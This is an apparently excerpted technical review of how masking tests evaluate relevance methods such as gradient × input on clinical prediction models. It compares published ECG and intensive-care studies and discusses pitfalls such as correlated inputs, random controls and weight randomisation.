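The blurring results alone don't prove that ROAR is at fault. The inequality limits how much information the scores contain, but a ranking's usefulness also depends on the order in which it puts the pixels. Reversing a good ranking makes it useless without losing any information. Smoothing noisy scores loses some information but may well put the right pixels at the top.

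Their comparison of two random masks is more convincing. A network retrained on photographs of birds reached 71.0% accuracy when a random 50% of pixels were masked, but 28.2% when the mask was one random rectangle of the same area. Neither mask used the model, so the difference of 43 percentage points came from the mask's shape. That is far larger than the gaps between random and basic gradient rankings in Hooker and colleagues' study. Masking by the squared and averaged gradients that did so well in that study tended to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may also come from shape.

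Song and colleagues recommend against ranking methods by ROAR score alone, and suggest also reporting how patchy or smooth each mask is. Their evidence comes from images. The bias should be weaker for unordered lists of diagnosis codes, but it could be just as strong for heart traces and hourly readings, which is another reason to match the run lengths of random and ranked masks.

### Models trained to accept masks

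The developer can also train the model from the start to handle masked inputs, then test it without retraining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with RoBERTa, a language model whose initial training already includes a mask token. They left half the texts in each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of words at random. The intact texts preserve the model's normal performance, and the varying rate exposes it to both light and heavy masking, which EVAL-X's training does not do.

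Training on randomly masked inputs removes most of the objections to ROAR. The tested model is the one in use, it has been trained on masked inputs, and the random training masks contain no information about the outcome. Madsen and colleagues (2024) also checked whether test texts masked by relevance were in-distribution, by comparing the network's internal activations on them with those on randomly masked texts. The texts masked by relevance appeared consistently in-distribution only for the models trained with masking.

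They then masked words in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and measured the area between the performance curves for random and ranked masking. A result of 0% means the ranking did no better than random, and 100% means performance fell immediately to its level with every word masked. Ranking by the absolute size of gradient × input scored 23.5% on film-review sentiment and 92.0% on a reading task. Ranking by signed score gave −12.2% on the reviews, which is worse than random, and 65.7% on the reading task. The result therefore depends on both the task and how the tester treats the sign.

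Training on masked data did not lower average performance on 16 data sets, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reading tasks, training the larger model was unstable in up to three of five runs.

A hospital can't retrain a model it already uses on masked data without replacing the model. In health records, masked values and values that were never measured also need separate codes. If they share a code, random masking teaches the model to disregard which tests doctors ordered.

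### When to retrain

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Check explanations of a model already in use | Fixed weights, with two replacements |
| Decide whether a hospital could stop collecting some inputs | Retraining, with the same mask for everyone |
| Develop a new model that will come with explanations | Training with random masks, then testing that model |
| Compare relevance methods for a type of model | Fixed weights first, with retraining as a second opinion |

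A clinician who wants to know why an alarm sounded needs a test of the model that triggered it. ROAR tests retrained models instead, so a ranking that fails ROAR may still describe the original model correctly. For decisions about data collection, such as whether to drop a blood test, the retrained model is the relevant one because the hospital would retrain first.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for tabular records than for photographs. Katakam's 200 retraining runs took about seven hours on one graphics processor. But comparing a global ranking with the minimum of 19 random sets requires 20 models for each share of features masked, or 100 if each model is trained five times.

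Anyone who retrains with a separate mask for each patient should also train a model on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. If that model predicts the outcome clearly better than chance, the ROAR result reflects which values were masked as well as the information in the remaining values. The test should then be repeated with replacement values that are harder to detect, or with one global mask for all patients, before drawing any conclusion about the ranking.

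## What the test has shown in clinical models

Few published masking tests of clinical models include gradient × input. Most test integrated gradients, attention weights or scores that the network produces itself. When one of those methods passes, that doesn't show that gradient × input would pass too.

### Gradient × input on heart traces and intensive-care records

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, compared 12 relevance methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, starting each network from different random weights. Each input was a median beat, a single averaged heartbeat, from eight leads. The test set held 1,351 recordings from 250 patients, and the mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

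For each method, they ranked the readings by absolute score and replaced them 1% at a time, up to 30%. They replaced each reading with a value on a straight line between neighbouring readings, plus random noise, a technique adapted from ROAD.

| Ranking | AUC after masking 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | about 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | about 0.65 |
| Size of the gradient | about 0.65 |
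| DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Masking the features ranked highest by gradient × input lowered the model's score more than masking those ranked highest by most of the other methods, including integrated gradients. But the paper reports no random masking, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.95 to 0.65 is due to the ranking.

Random masking might have had a large effect in the study by Arends and colleagues, because they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the traces are in millivolts, which the paper doesn't state, that is about the height of the tallest normal P waves. Noise of that size on 30% of the readings could hide small waves wherever it fell. In the xECGArch study, interpolating over random readings without adding noise had almost no effect until about 70% of them were masked.

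A figure caption describes the replacement differently, as the interpolated value multiplied by noise. If the caption is right, masking would disturb the trace most where it is tallest, which would favour methods that rank tall readings highly, as gradient × input tends to do. Also masking readings in random order would have settled much of this with little extra computing, since Arends and colleagues report that most of the computing went into the relevance scores rather than running the networks.

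Masking the features that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced performance the most, although its maps still partly resembled the originals after the researchers had randomised a network's weights. They also found that maps from networks trained for the same diagnosis agreed only moderately, with mean correlations between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. They treat this as a weakness of the methods, but the networks may rely on different parts of the heartbeat. Masking could test that. If a network's performance falls more when features are masked by its own ranking than by the ranking of another network trained for the same diagnosis, the maps differ because the networks rely on different features.

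Li and colleagues included a random order for comparison. Their transformers predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care, with separate models for charted events, clinical notes and vital signs from bedside monitors. They removed inputs in order of absolute score, starting with the least relevant, plotted AUC against the amount removed, and measured the area under that curve. Removing irrelevant inputs should lower AUC only slightly, so a larger area indicates a better ranking.

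The paper's results table lists "LRP" and "LRPTrans", the version with frozen attention weights, but has no row called gradient × input. The LRP row is almost certainly plain gradient × input. The paper's equations for the basic method multiply each input by its gradient. According to the text, the improved method also beats "the basic Gradient × Input method" on events and notes. Only the LRP row fits that description, because it ties with LRPTrans on vital signs.

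| Ranking | Charted events | Clinical notes | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| Attention rollout (all layers combined) | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.703 |
| Gradient × input ("LRP") | 0.767 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
| With frozen attention ("LRPTrans") | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.708 |

Gradient × input beat the random order by 0.022 on charted events, 0.039 on notes and 0.015 on vital signs. These gaps look small, but there was limited room for improvement. The intact models' AUCs of 0.842, 0.786 and 0.728 are rough ceilings for the areas, because a ranking could reach them only if removing inputs never lowered the AUC. Gradient × input covered about 23%, 48% and 43% of the distance from random to the ceiling, respectively.

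On charted events, however, plain gradient-times-input came last of the five methods compared with random masking. Both attention rankings did better, so the paper's general statement that gradient methods beat attention doesn't hold in this case.

This experiment masks the least relevant inputs first, so it mainly tests the bottom of the ranking. It supports the claim that the model can do without inputs with gradient × input scores near zero, but gives only indirect evidence about the top five or ten inputs. The paper omits the replacement value, the number of random orders and any confidence intervals for these areas. The test set contains 121 deaths, so an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.02. Using the same patients for every ranking removes part of that noise, but the gap of 0.015 on vital signs could still be due to chance.

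The firmest result for gradient × input on clinical data therefore remains xECGArch, where it beat random masking with both replacements.

### Alerts, atria and the size of the random effect

The SepsisLens test has better controls than either study above. Ou and Li masked one, three or five variables at each patient's first correct alert, using three separately trained models.

| Variables masked | Alerts cancelled, top | Alerts cancelled, random | Alerts cancelled, bottom |
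|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 63.0% | 30.4% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 84.3% | 40.7% |

Masking one random variable out of 31 cancelled more than a third of the alerts, probably largely because the test was run at the first alert. At that point the predicted risk has only just crossed the threshold, so a slight fall brings it back under. Masking the bottom five variables barely lowered the average predicted probability but still cancelled 40.7% of alerts. Repeating the test a few hours after the first alert would show how many alerts depend on the top variables once the risk is well above the threshold.

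Masking the top-ranked variables had a larger effect than masking random ones, by 25.4 percentage points when three were masked and 11.3 when five were masked. Testing only with five masked would have understated the ranking's advantage over random masking.

Five randomly chosen variables include, on average, only 0.8 of the top five, yet masking them lowered the probability about three-quarters as much as masking the top five did. The drop of 0.195 was also larger than that of five single maskings added together ($5 \times 0.029 = 0.145$). Perhaps several variables carry the same evidence, so the probability falls much only when several are masked together. Or perhaps records with no heart rate or blood pressure measurements are unlike those the model was trained on. Ou and Li used only one replacement for masked values, so their results fit both explanations.

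Without such controls, a large drop is hard to interpret. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) zeroes the 15% of inputs that a classifier's own explanation ranks highest, and reports that the AUC fell by 23% on a set of heart recordings and by 64% on the Epilepsy data set. The AUC can't start above 1, so the second drop leaves at most 0.36, which is lower than the score of about 0.5 expected from a model with no information. The zeros must have pushed predictions the wrong way, so the drop measures more than the loss of information. The paper also masks each competing model's inputs using that model's own explanation, so the largest drop may reflect the most fragile model rather than the best ranking.

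Brody and colleagues compared Grad-CAM masking with random masking in a network that estimates the volume and pumping function of the left atrium from an electrocardiogram. They trained it on UK Biobank participants who had also had a heart MRI, and its estimates correlated with the MRI measurements at 0.50 for volume and 0.40 for pumping function. They zeroed the 5, 10, 20 or 30% of regions that Grad-CAM scored highest, then zeroed the same share of random regions, averaging five repeats. They report in the main text that Grad-CAM masking did "substantially greater" damage, and give the figures in a supplement.

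This result suggests that, although Grad-CAM came last among the 12 methods Arends and colleagues compared, masking its top-ranked features could still harm a model's performance more than masking random ones.

Brody and colleagues measured the damage by correlation with the MRI values, mean squared error and mean absolute error. Correlation, like the AUC, stays the same if masking moves every estimate by an equal amount, while both errors usually change. If the errors rose much more than the correlation fell, zeroing mostly shifted the estimates instead of removing the information that distinguishes one patient's atrium from another's. Five repeats are few for a p-value, but with thousands of recordings the average random effect is probably steady. The paper doesn't specify whether the random regions were as long and unbroken as the Grad-CAM ones, which is a bigger concern.

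### Method rankings that change with the test

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares many methods on several kinds of network and includes a random ranking in every comparison. Its own method, TI-SAE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few reusable patterns. The models predict death, readmission and long stays from 48 hours of intensive care data, using 28,626 episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV.

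The table gives each network's AOPC, which here means the change in predicted probability averaged over several masking levels, then over tasks and data sets.

| Ranking | Discrete transformer | Pretrained discrete | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
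| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Masking the readings ranked highest by integrated gradients did between 5 and 30 times as much damage as masking by the random ranking. The ratio exaggerates the method's advantage because the random effect is close to zero. Masking replaced each reading with the patient's nearest reading of the same variable, so a lactate of 6.0 might become 5.8, and such changes barely affect a prediction when they are scattered. The study also tested deleting readings and replacing them with training medians, but presents the nearest-reading results as the main ones because they are the most realistic.

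TI-SAE led on four of the five networks. Its training helped somewhat, because one part of TI-SAE learns to select patterns whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the test measures. Integrated gradients had no such training. On STraTS, TI-SAE fell well behind, which the paper attributes to a network design that doesn't keep the variables separate enough internally.

Integrated gradients beat WinIT on all five networks in the sparse-autoencoder study, but in the mortality test by Leung and colleagues, WinIT lowered the AUC five times as much as integrated gradients. The two tests masked different things, so neither shows which method is better in general. The sparse-autoencoder study changed individual readings, while Leung and colleagues removed a reading together with all later readings of the same variable, which suits WinIT because it is designed to capture delayed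 effects.

Masking results can also differ between patient groups. The study ran a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III, unchanged, on later patients from MIMIC-IV. The AUC barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.864, but the AOPC for integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The AOPC for attention weights was similar in both groups, at 0.100 and 0.097. Because a ranking method can lose about half its effect in a new group while the model stays accurate, the masking test is worth repeating whenever a hospital revalidates a model.

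The PyHealth benchmark by Fan and colleagues compares six methods and a random ranking on MIMIC-IV. The tasks are predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each task uses three networks: StageNet (a recurrent network), StageNet with an attention layer, and a transformer. Each method is therefore tested on nine combinations of task and network, except the Chefer method, which is tested on only six because it weights attention maps by their gradients and so needs attention layers.

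| Method | Comparisons won against random |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

If the comparisons were independent, a method no better than random masking would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. The bottom two rows are therefore weak evidence that those methods beat random masking. DeepLIFT's three losses were all on networks with attention. The counts also don't show how large each win was, and with about 1,000 patients per comparison, even a trivial advantage could produce a win.

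Fan and colleagues tested GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention and normalisation layers, but did not test gradient × input by name. On StageNet, which has no attention, GIM "practically reduces to" gradient × input. It ranked first on StageNet in one task. That was its only win over integrated gradients in nine comparisons, so it must have lost to them in StageNet's other two tasks.

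The ketoacidosis results may depend on very few patients. Given its accuracy of 0.995 and F1 score of 0.168, StageNet flags at most about five patients in 1,000. If the benchmark kept PyHealth's default filter, which ignores patients with a predicted risk below 50%, then only a handful of the sampled patients were included in the results. The transformer's length-of-stay results are also doubtful, because its accuracy was 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. Fan and colleagues suggest that poor training explains why the Chefer method did badly there.

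### GARLIC's retrained halves

Wang and colleagues tested GARLIC on P12 and P19, public intensive-care data sets for predicting death and sepsis. They kept half of each patient's readings and trained a model from scratch on that half. They kept either the top half by GARLIC's built-in scores, the bottom half or a random half, with five training runs for each.

| Readings kept | P12, AUC | P12, AUPRC | P19, AUC | P19, AUPRC |
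|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.864 | 0.569 | 0.910 | 0.553 |
| Top half | 0.856 | 0.530 | 0.880 | 0.482 |
| Random half | 0.747 | 0.355 | 0.847 | 0.408 |
| Bottom half | 0.711 | 0.335 | 0.825 | 0.334 |

The order is as predicted in all four columns. Wang and colleagues went further than most by testing whether the top half is as good as the full record. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. They used an equivalence test, which asks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. With $\delta$ for the margin, the test has to reject both of these hypotheses:

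$$\mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_{\text{top}} \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_{\text{top}} \le -\delta$$

GARLIC passed the equivalence test in every column, but the margins were generous, at 0.05 for AUC and 0.10 for AUPRC. On P19, keeping only the top-ranked half of the readings lowered AUPRC by 0.071, which still counted as equivalent. Yet the paper presents GARLIC's lead of about 0.06 over the next-best model on P12 as a significant improvement, which is inconsistent with treating a 0.071 loss as negligible. For DARNN, a weaker model in the same study, keeping only the bottom-ranked half lowered AUPRC on P19 by just 0.055, which would also fall within the margin.

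The other test, Page's L, checks whether the results follow the predicted order of all, top, random and bottom. The full record nearly always comes first, even if the ranking is uninformative. If it comes first in all five runs and the other three conditions fall in random order, the expected value of the statistic already gives a p-value of about 0.01. The RETAIN model passed on P12 with $p = 0.013$, although its AUC was lower with the random half (0.729) than with the bottom half (0.762). GARLIC's p-values, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, are too small for this flaw to explain. Leaving the full record out of the ordering would remove the problem.

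When a model is retrained on masked data, the pattern of missing readings can reveal the outcome. GARLIC receives a flag for whether each reading was observed, so if masked readings are flagged as unobserved, the retrained model can use the flags to infer which readings the ranking chose. The top and bottom halves are complements, so their flags carry the same information, and leakage is unlikely to explain the AUC gap of 0.145 between them on P12. A random half carries no information about the ranking, so leakage could account for part of the top half's lead of 0.109 over it. As in the MIMIC-IV study by Meng and colleagues, the result applies to the retrained models, not the original one.

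### A null result for cited evidence

Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, tested a language model that cites findings from a patient's record before it predicts death, a long stay or readmission. The citations act as a crude relevance ranking, with cited findings above uncited ones. The model accesses the record through a global memory that summarises the whole record and a local memory that holds selected events.

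For 2,062 test cases, they masked the local-memory entries for the cited findings and had the model write a new response. As a control, they masked the same number of uncited entries of similar informativeness, which is based on how rare a finding is. The difference in AUC between the two was −0.003 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.002), so masking the cited evidence changed the answers about as much as masking the control evidence did.

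This result deserves weight because the control is better matched than in most of the positive studies, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out an extra loss of more than about 0.01. But the masked findings could still reach the model through the global memory, and the new responses suggest that they did. Masking the cited entries made the model drop those findings only 1.7 percentage points more often than control masking did. A version of the model with no local memory had almost the same AUC as the full one (0.864 and 0.866).

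The experiment shows that the model's answers don't depend on the local copy of the cited evidence, but they may still depend on the evidence itself. Deleting the cited events from the record before the model reads it would test this directly, because it would remove the evidence along with the local copy. The average change in each patient's predicted risk would also be a more sensitive measure than the AUC.

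### Designs and results side by side

| Study | Data | Scores | Replacement | Control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arends and colleagues | 1,351 heart traces, 90 networks | Gradient × input and 11 others | Interpolation plus noise | None reported | AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | MIMIC-III, 4,729 stays | Gradient × input and 4 others | Not stated | Random order | Area 0.015 to 0.039 above random |
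| Ou and Li | MIMIC-IV, first correct alerts | Built in | Never-observed state | 20 random draws, bottom | 95.6% of alerts cancelled, random 84.3% |
| Brody and colleagues | UK Biobank heart traces | Grad-CAM | Zero | 5 random repeats | More damage than random |
| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* | MIMIC-III and IV, 5 networks | TI-SAE, integrated gradients and others | Nearest reading; two others | Random ranking | Integrated gradients 0.031 to 0.067, random 0.002 to 0.007 |
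| Fan and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, about 1,000 patients per task | Six methods | Not stated (library default is zero) | Random ranking | Three methods always beat random, three did not |
| Wang and colleagues | P12 and P19 | Built in | Masked, then retrained | Random and bottom halves | Top half 0.03 to 0.11 above random in AUC |
| Shin and Kim | MIMIC-IV, 2,062 cases | Citations | Masked memory entries | Matched uncited entries | No detectable difference in AUC |

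In the studies with a random control, the better-performing scores usually beat it, though often by less than a reader would infer from the headline figure. Apart from Shin and Kim, the studies matched their random masks to the ranked ones only by the amount masked, if at all. None reports matching the length of masked stretches, so some of the published gaps between ranked and random masking are probably too large for hourly readings and heart traces.

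Six of the eight studies use MIMIC data, which come from a single Boston hospital. None of the eight tests a global ranking of diagnoses, drugs or laboratory values, so they do not directly support published lists of leading risk factors, such as the one from the pancreatic cancer model. None tests gradient × input on a risk model by masking inputs with two stated replacements, comparing the results with matched random masks, and measuring the change in each patient's predicted risk. That experiment would need no new data and, for a model with a few dozen inputs, very little computing.

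## Results that mislead, and the checks that expose them

A masking test can give the wrong answer even with sensible replacements and matched random masks. A ranking that describes the model correctly can fail the test, usually because several inputs carry the same information, and a ranking that is mostly wrong can pass.

### Correct rankings that fail

Suppose a model computes log-odds of $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every patient because the database stores one result under two names. For a patient with both values at 1, gradient × input correctly gives each a score of 2. Setting $x_1$ to zero halves every patient's log-odds but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A tester who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model ignores $x_1$, although it is one of two equally important inputs. Comparing predicted risks before and after masking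 reveals the effect, with this patient's risk falling from 98% to 88%.

Masking the top features of a correct ranking can even lower the AUC less than random masking does. Suppose the model has a third input with half the weight of the others, so that the log-odds are $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$. All three inputs are standard normal, and $x_3$ is independent of the other two. If the model's log-odds are correct, the AUC after masking depends only on how closely the remaining log-odds follow the original ones.

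| Masked | What remains | Correlation with the original log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $2x_2 + x_3$ | 0.976 |
| $x_3$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.970 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | $2x_2$ | 0.970 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ | 0.243 |

Masking $x_3$ does slightly more damage than masking $x_1$, because $x_2$ can replace $x_1$ but no other input can replace $x_3$. The correct ranking therefore does worse than random masking when one input is masked, but much better when two are masked.

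In real data, the effect of masking two inputs together also isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* masked pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

| Predicted condition | Inputs masked | Fall in AUC, each alone | Sum | Fall in AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | Two estimates of kidney filtration | 0.043 and 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
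| Myelodysplastic syndromes | Red-cell count and haemoglobin | 0.046 and 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glucose and age | 0.036 and 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.066 |

In all three rows, masking both inputs had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. Both kidney estimates are calculated from the same creatinine value and the patient's age, so when one is masked, much of its information is still available from the other. The middle row is weak evidence because it includes only four patients with the condition. The sum can also overestimate the effect of masking both inputs, as it does for a product of two inputs.

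Age is the clearest example of duplicated information in this study. Masking it lowered the AUC for cardiovascular disease and for death more than masking any other input, yet retraining the model without age changed the median AUC by only 0.004. The retrained model could recover age from the kidney estimates. Leaving out age lowered the AUC by 0.024 on records from a US myeloma registry that lacks those estimates.

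### Masking correlated inputs together

The usual remedy is to mask related inputs together. The tester computes correlations between inputs in the training patients, groups inputs whose correlation exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, and adds up each patient's signed scores within each group. The tester then ranks the groups, masks the top-ranked ones, and compares the effect with that of masking random groups of similar size. In the first example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group with a score of $4x_1$, and masking it reduces the AUC to 0.5.

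Masking a group of correlated features can show that the model relies on kidney function, but not whether it uses creatinine or urea. The correlation threshold for grouping features is also arbitrary, so it helps to check that the result holds at a second threshold. Because the groups reflect correlations in the patient data, a group may include a feature that the model ignores entirely.

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, use the model's behaviour to find groups of inputs instead. For every pair of inputs, they calculate how much one matters when the other is present. Two inputs are interchangeable if each loses its influence when the other is present. In the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the words "worst", "awful" and "surprisingly" all had high ordinary scores. The pairwise scores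 showed that "worst" and "awful" were interchangeable. "Surprisingly" lost its influence when "worst" was present, but not the other way round.

The same method should group creatinine and urea in the kidney alarm that sounds for either. A model with 31 variables has 930 ordered pairs, which is manageable. A model with 1,000 diagnosis codes has 999,000, so a tester would have to limit the search to a shortlist.

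### Poor rankings that pass

A ranking can easily beat random masking even when most of its order is wrong. In a hypothetical patient with 20 recorded inputs, masking either of two strong inputs lowers the log-odds by 1.5, masking any of nine weak ones lowers them by 0.2, and masking the other nine has no effect. A ranking puts the two strong inputs first, then the nine with no effect, then the nine weak ones. Masking its top five lowers the log-odds by 3.0, compared with 1.2 on average for a random five, even though everything from third place down is in the wrong order.

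To test the rest of the ranking, the tester can leave the top two inputs in place and mask the next five. In this example, masking those five has no effect. Masking five chosen at random from the 18 inputs below the top two lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so the ranking correctly fails the test.

Some rankings pass the masking test without using the model, which is why the comparisons with prevalence, variance and signal height matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested one such ranking on a network that classifies small photographs. They ranked pixels with an edge detector, a simple filter that highlights outlines without using the network. When they masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector did best and gradient × input did worst. An edge detector ranks large areas of flat colour last, and replacing those with an average colour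 removes little information, whatever the network has learned.

An average over patients can also hide scores that fail for many of them. If the top-ranked input is the right one in 700 of 1,000 patients and irrelevant in the other 300, masking it might lower the log-odds by 1.0 in the first group and leave them unchanged in the second. The average drop of 0.7 would easily exceed a drop of, say, 0.2 from random masking, with a very small p-value, even though the explanations would be worthless for the second group.

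Histograms of each patient's gap between ranked and random masking would reveal this, as would separate results by age, sex and diagnosis. Tomsett and colleagues found that results varied between image classes, with frogs scoring better than other classes on some measures and worse on others. But a small gap for one patient doesn't prove the scores are wrong, because duplicated evidence also shrinks the gap. Masking correlated features together in those patients would help to distinguish these causes.

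### Randomising the model's weights

Relevance scores should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, from the output down to the input, and comparing the new relevance maps with the originals after each step. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed even after all the trained weights had been replaced.

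The outline of a bird stayed visible in gradient × input maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between absolute scores also stayed high, because the sizes of the scores still followed the picture. Their signs depended on the network, so the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but their gradient × input maps still showed recognisable digits.

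The multiplication by the input explains both results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed maps with several related methods, including integrated gradients, but left out the final multiplication. For a network trained on random labels, these maps looked random, while the multiplied versions kept the structure of the input.

The effect is strongest when most inputs are zero, as in a record of diagnosis codes. If a patient has 20 of 1,000 possible codes, the 980 absent codes score zero under every model. The absolute scores from two models with unrelated weights would then have a rank correlation of about 0.9999, even if their orderings of the 20 recorded codes were unrelated. The comparison should cover only the recorded codes.

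Arends and colleagues repeated the weight test on one of their heart-trace networks, which detects atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original maps dropped within the first three steps for all 12 methods, about as fast as the network's AUC. It fell to nearly zero for gradient × input and all the other methods except the size of the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.

This is reassuring for gradient × input, but it comes from only one network. If the correlations used signed scores, they could also have reached zero while the absolute scores stayed similar, as in the bird pictures. Arends and colleagues ranked readings by absolute score in their masking test, so the relevant correlation is the one between absolute scores.

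SmoothGrad partly failed the weight test, but masking its top-ranked features did the most damage. These results are compatible because even an untrained network may respond most to the tall waves in a trace, and the trained network may really use those waves. Passing the weight test is also limited evidence that a ranking is correct, because the reverse of a correct ranking would still depend on the weights.

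Combining the two tests would be more informative. The tester can rank features by gradient × input computed from a network with random weights, then mask the top-ranked features in the trained network's inputs. If this reduces the trained network's performance as much as masking by its own ranking does, the learned gradients have contributed nothing.

### Agreement between training runs

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights, or seeds, usually gives similar accuracy but different relevance maps. In the heart-trace study by Arends and colleagues, the maps from most methods correlated only moderately between runs. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, with a mean correlation of 0.82, and guided Grad-CAM the least, at 0.29. The average correlation was 0.57 even for normal heart rhythm, where the researchers expected only a few parts of the beat to matter.

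It is reasonable to require that networks computing the same function get the same explanations, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that two networks compute the same function. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, one training run might produce a model that computes $4x_1$ and another a model that computes $4x_2$. The two models agree on every real patient, but masking $x_1$ affects only the first, so faithful scores have to differ between them.

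*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other. To be stable as well, the ranking must be the same for both models, so it can only tie the two features, which leaves it incomplete.

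Disagreement between random seeds limits what a published list of risk factors means, although it isn't evidence against the scores. If hypertension ranks first in one training run and twelfth in the next, its rank describes that run rather than the disease. Researchers can train five or ten models and report how often each input reaches the top ten. Averaging the scores over the runs gives a steadier list, but it may not describe the single model that a hospital uses.

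### Planting inputs with known importance

A more direct check is to add an input whose importance the tester controls. For instance, add an artificial marker to the records, present at random in 90% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive. On its own it has an AUC of 0.90, and a well-trained model should raise the log-odds by about 4.4 when it is present:

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 4.39$$

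After training, the tester first shuffles the marker between test patients. If the AUC drops, the model uses the marker, and gradient × input should rank it near the top in patients who have it. Without this step, a low rank could mean that the scores missed the marker or that the model never learned to use it. Katakam's artificial tasks had a related problem, since the networks had probably learned to use inputs that were supposed to be irrelevant.

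A marker present in 60% of deaths and 40% of survivors is harder to find than a strong one, because it has an AUC of 0.60 and should raise the log-odds by only 0.8. Planting an exact copy of a marker shows how duplicated information affects the scores, and adding a few columns of pure noise shows how high an irrelevant input can rank.

The drawback of planted inputs is that they test a model trained on altered records. Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create pictures with known correct maps, using simple drawing rules, but they could work out the maps only for very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to larger networks. Planted inputs are therefore more useful for finding bad scores than for confirming good ones.

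### Keeping only the top inputs

Masking everything except the top-ranked inputs can support a correct ranking that fails the ordinary masking test. In the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, keeping only $x_1$ leaves the AUC unchanged, which shows that $x_1$ alone provides enough information for the model.

But this check can mislead too. In the three-input model, the ranking puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and keeping those two gives a correlation of 0.970 with the original log-odds. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ gives 0.976. The pair with the highest scores is not the best pair to keep because $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and adds no new information, which a ranking of single inputs can't show.

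*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores a ranking by the area under the curve for adding pixels minus the area under the curve for deleting them. It also searches for rankings that do well on these curves, instead of computing relevance scores first and testing them afterwards, so good results on the same curves are partly guaranteed. The search could also find pixels that happen to confuse the network when blanked out.

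Results on these curves can depend on the settings, so the paper uses two kinds of replacement. It also measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. For a clinical model, the fairest test of an optimised ranking would use a replacement that the search did not use.

### Whether masking measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues examined the measures themselves, using 10,000 photographs, four relevance methods and the edge detector. They masked pixels by replacing them with either the average colour or random colours. When they masked the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour, but SHAP scored best with random colours.

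They also checked whether the methods finished in the same order on each image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same order, and 0 means the orders are random. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and with random colours it was 0.13.

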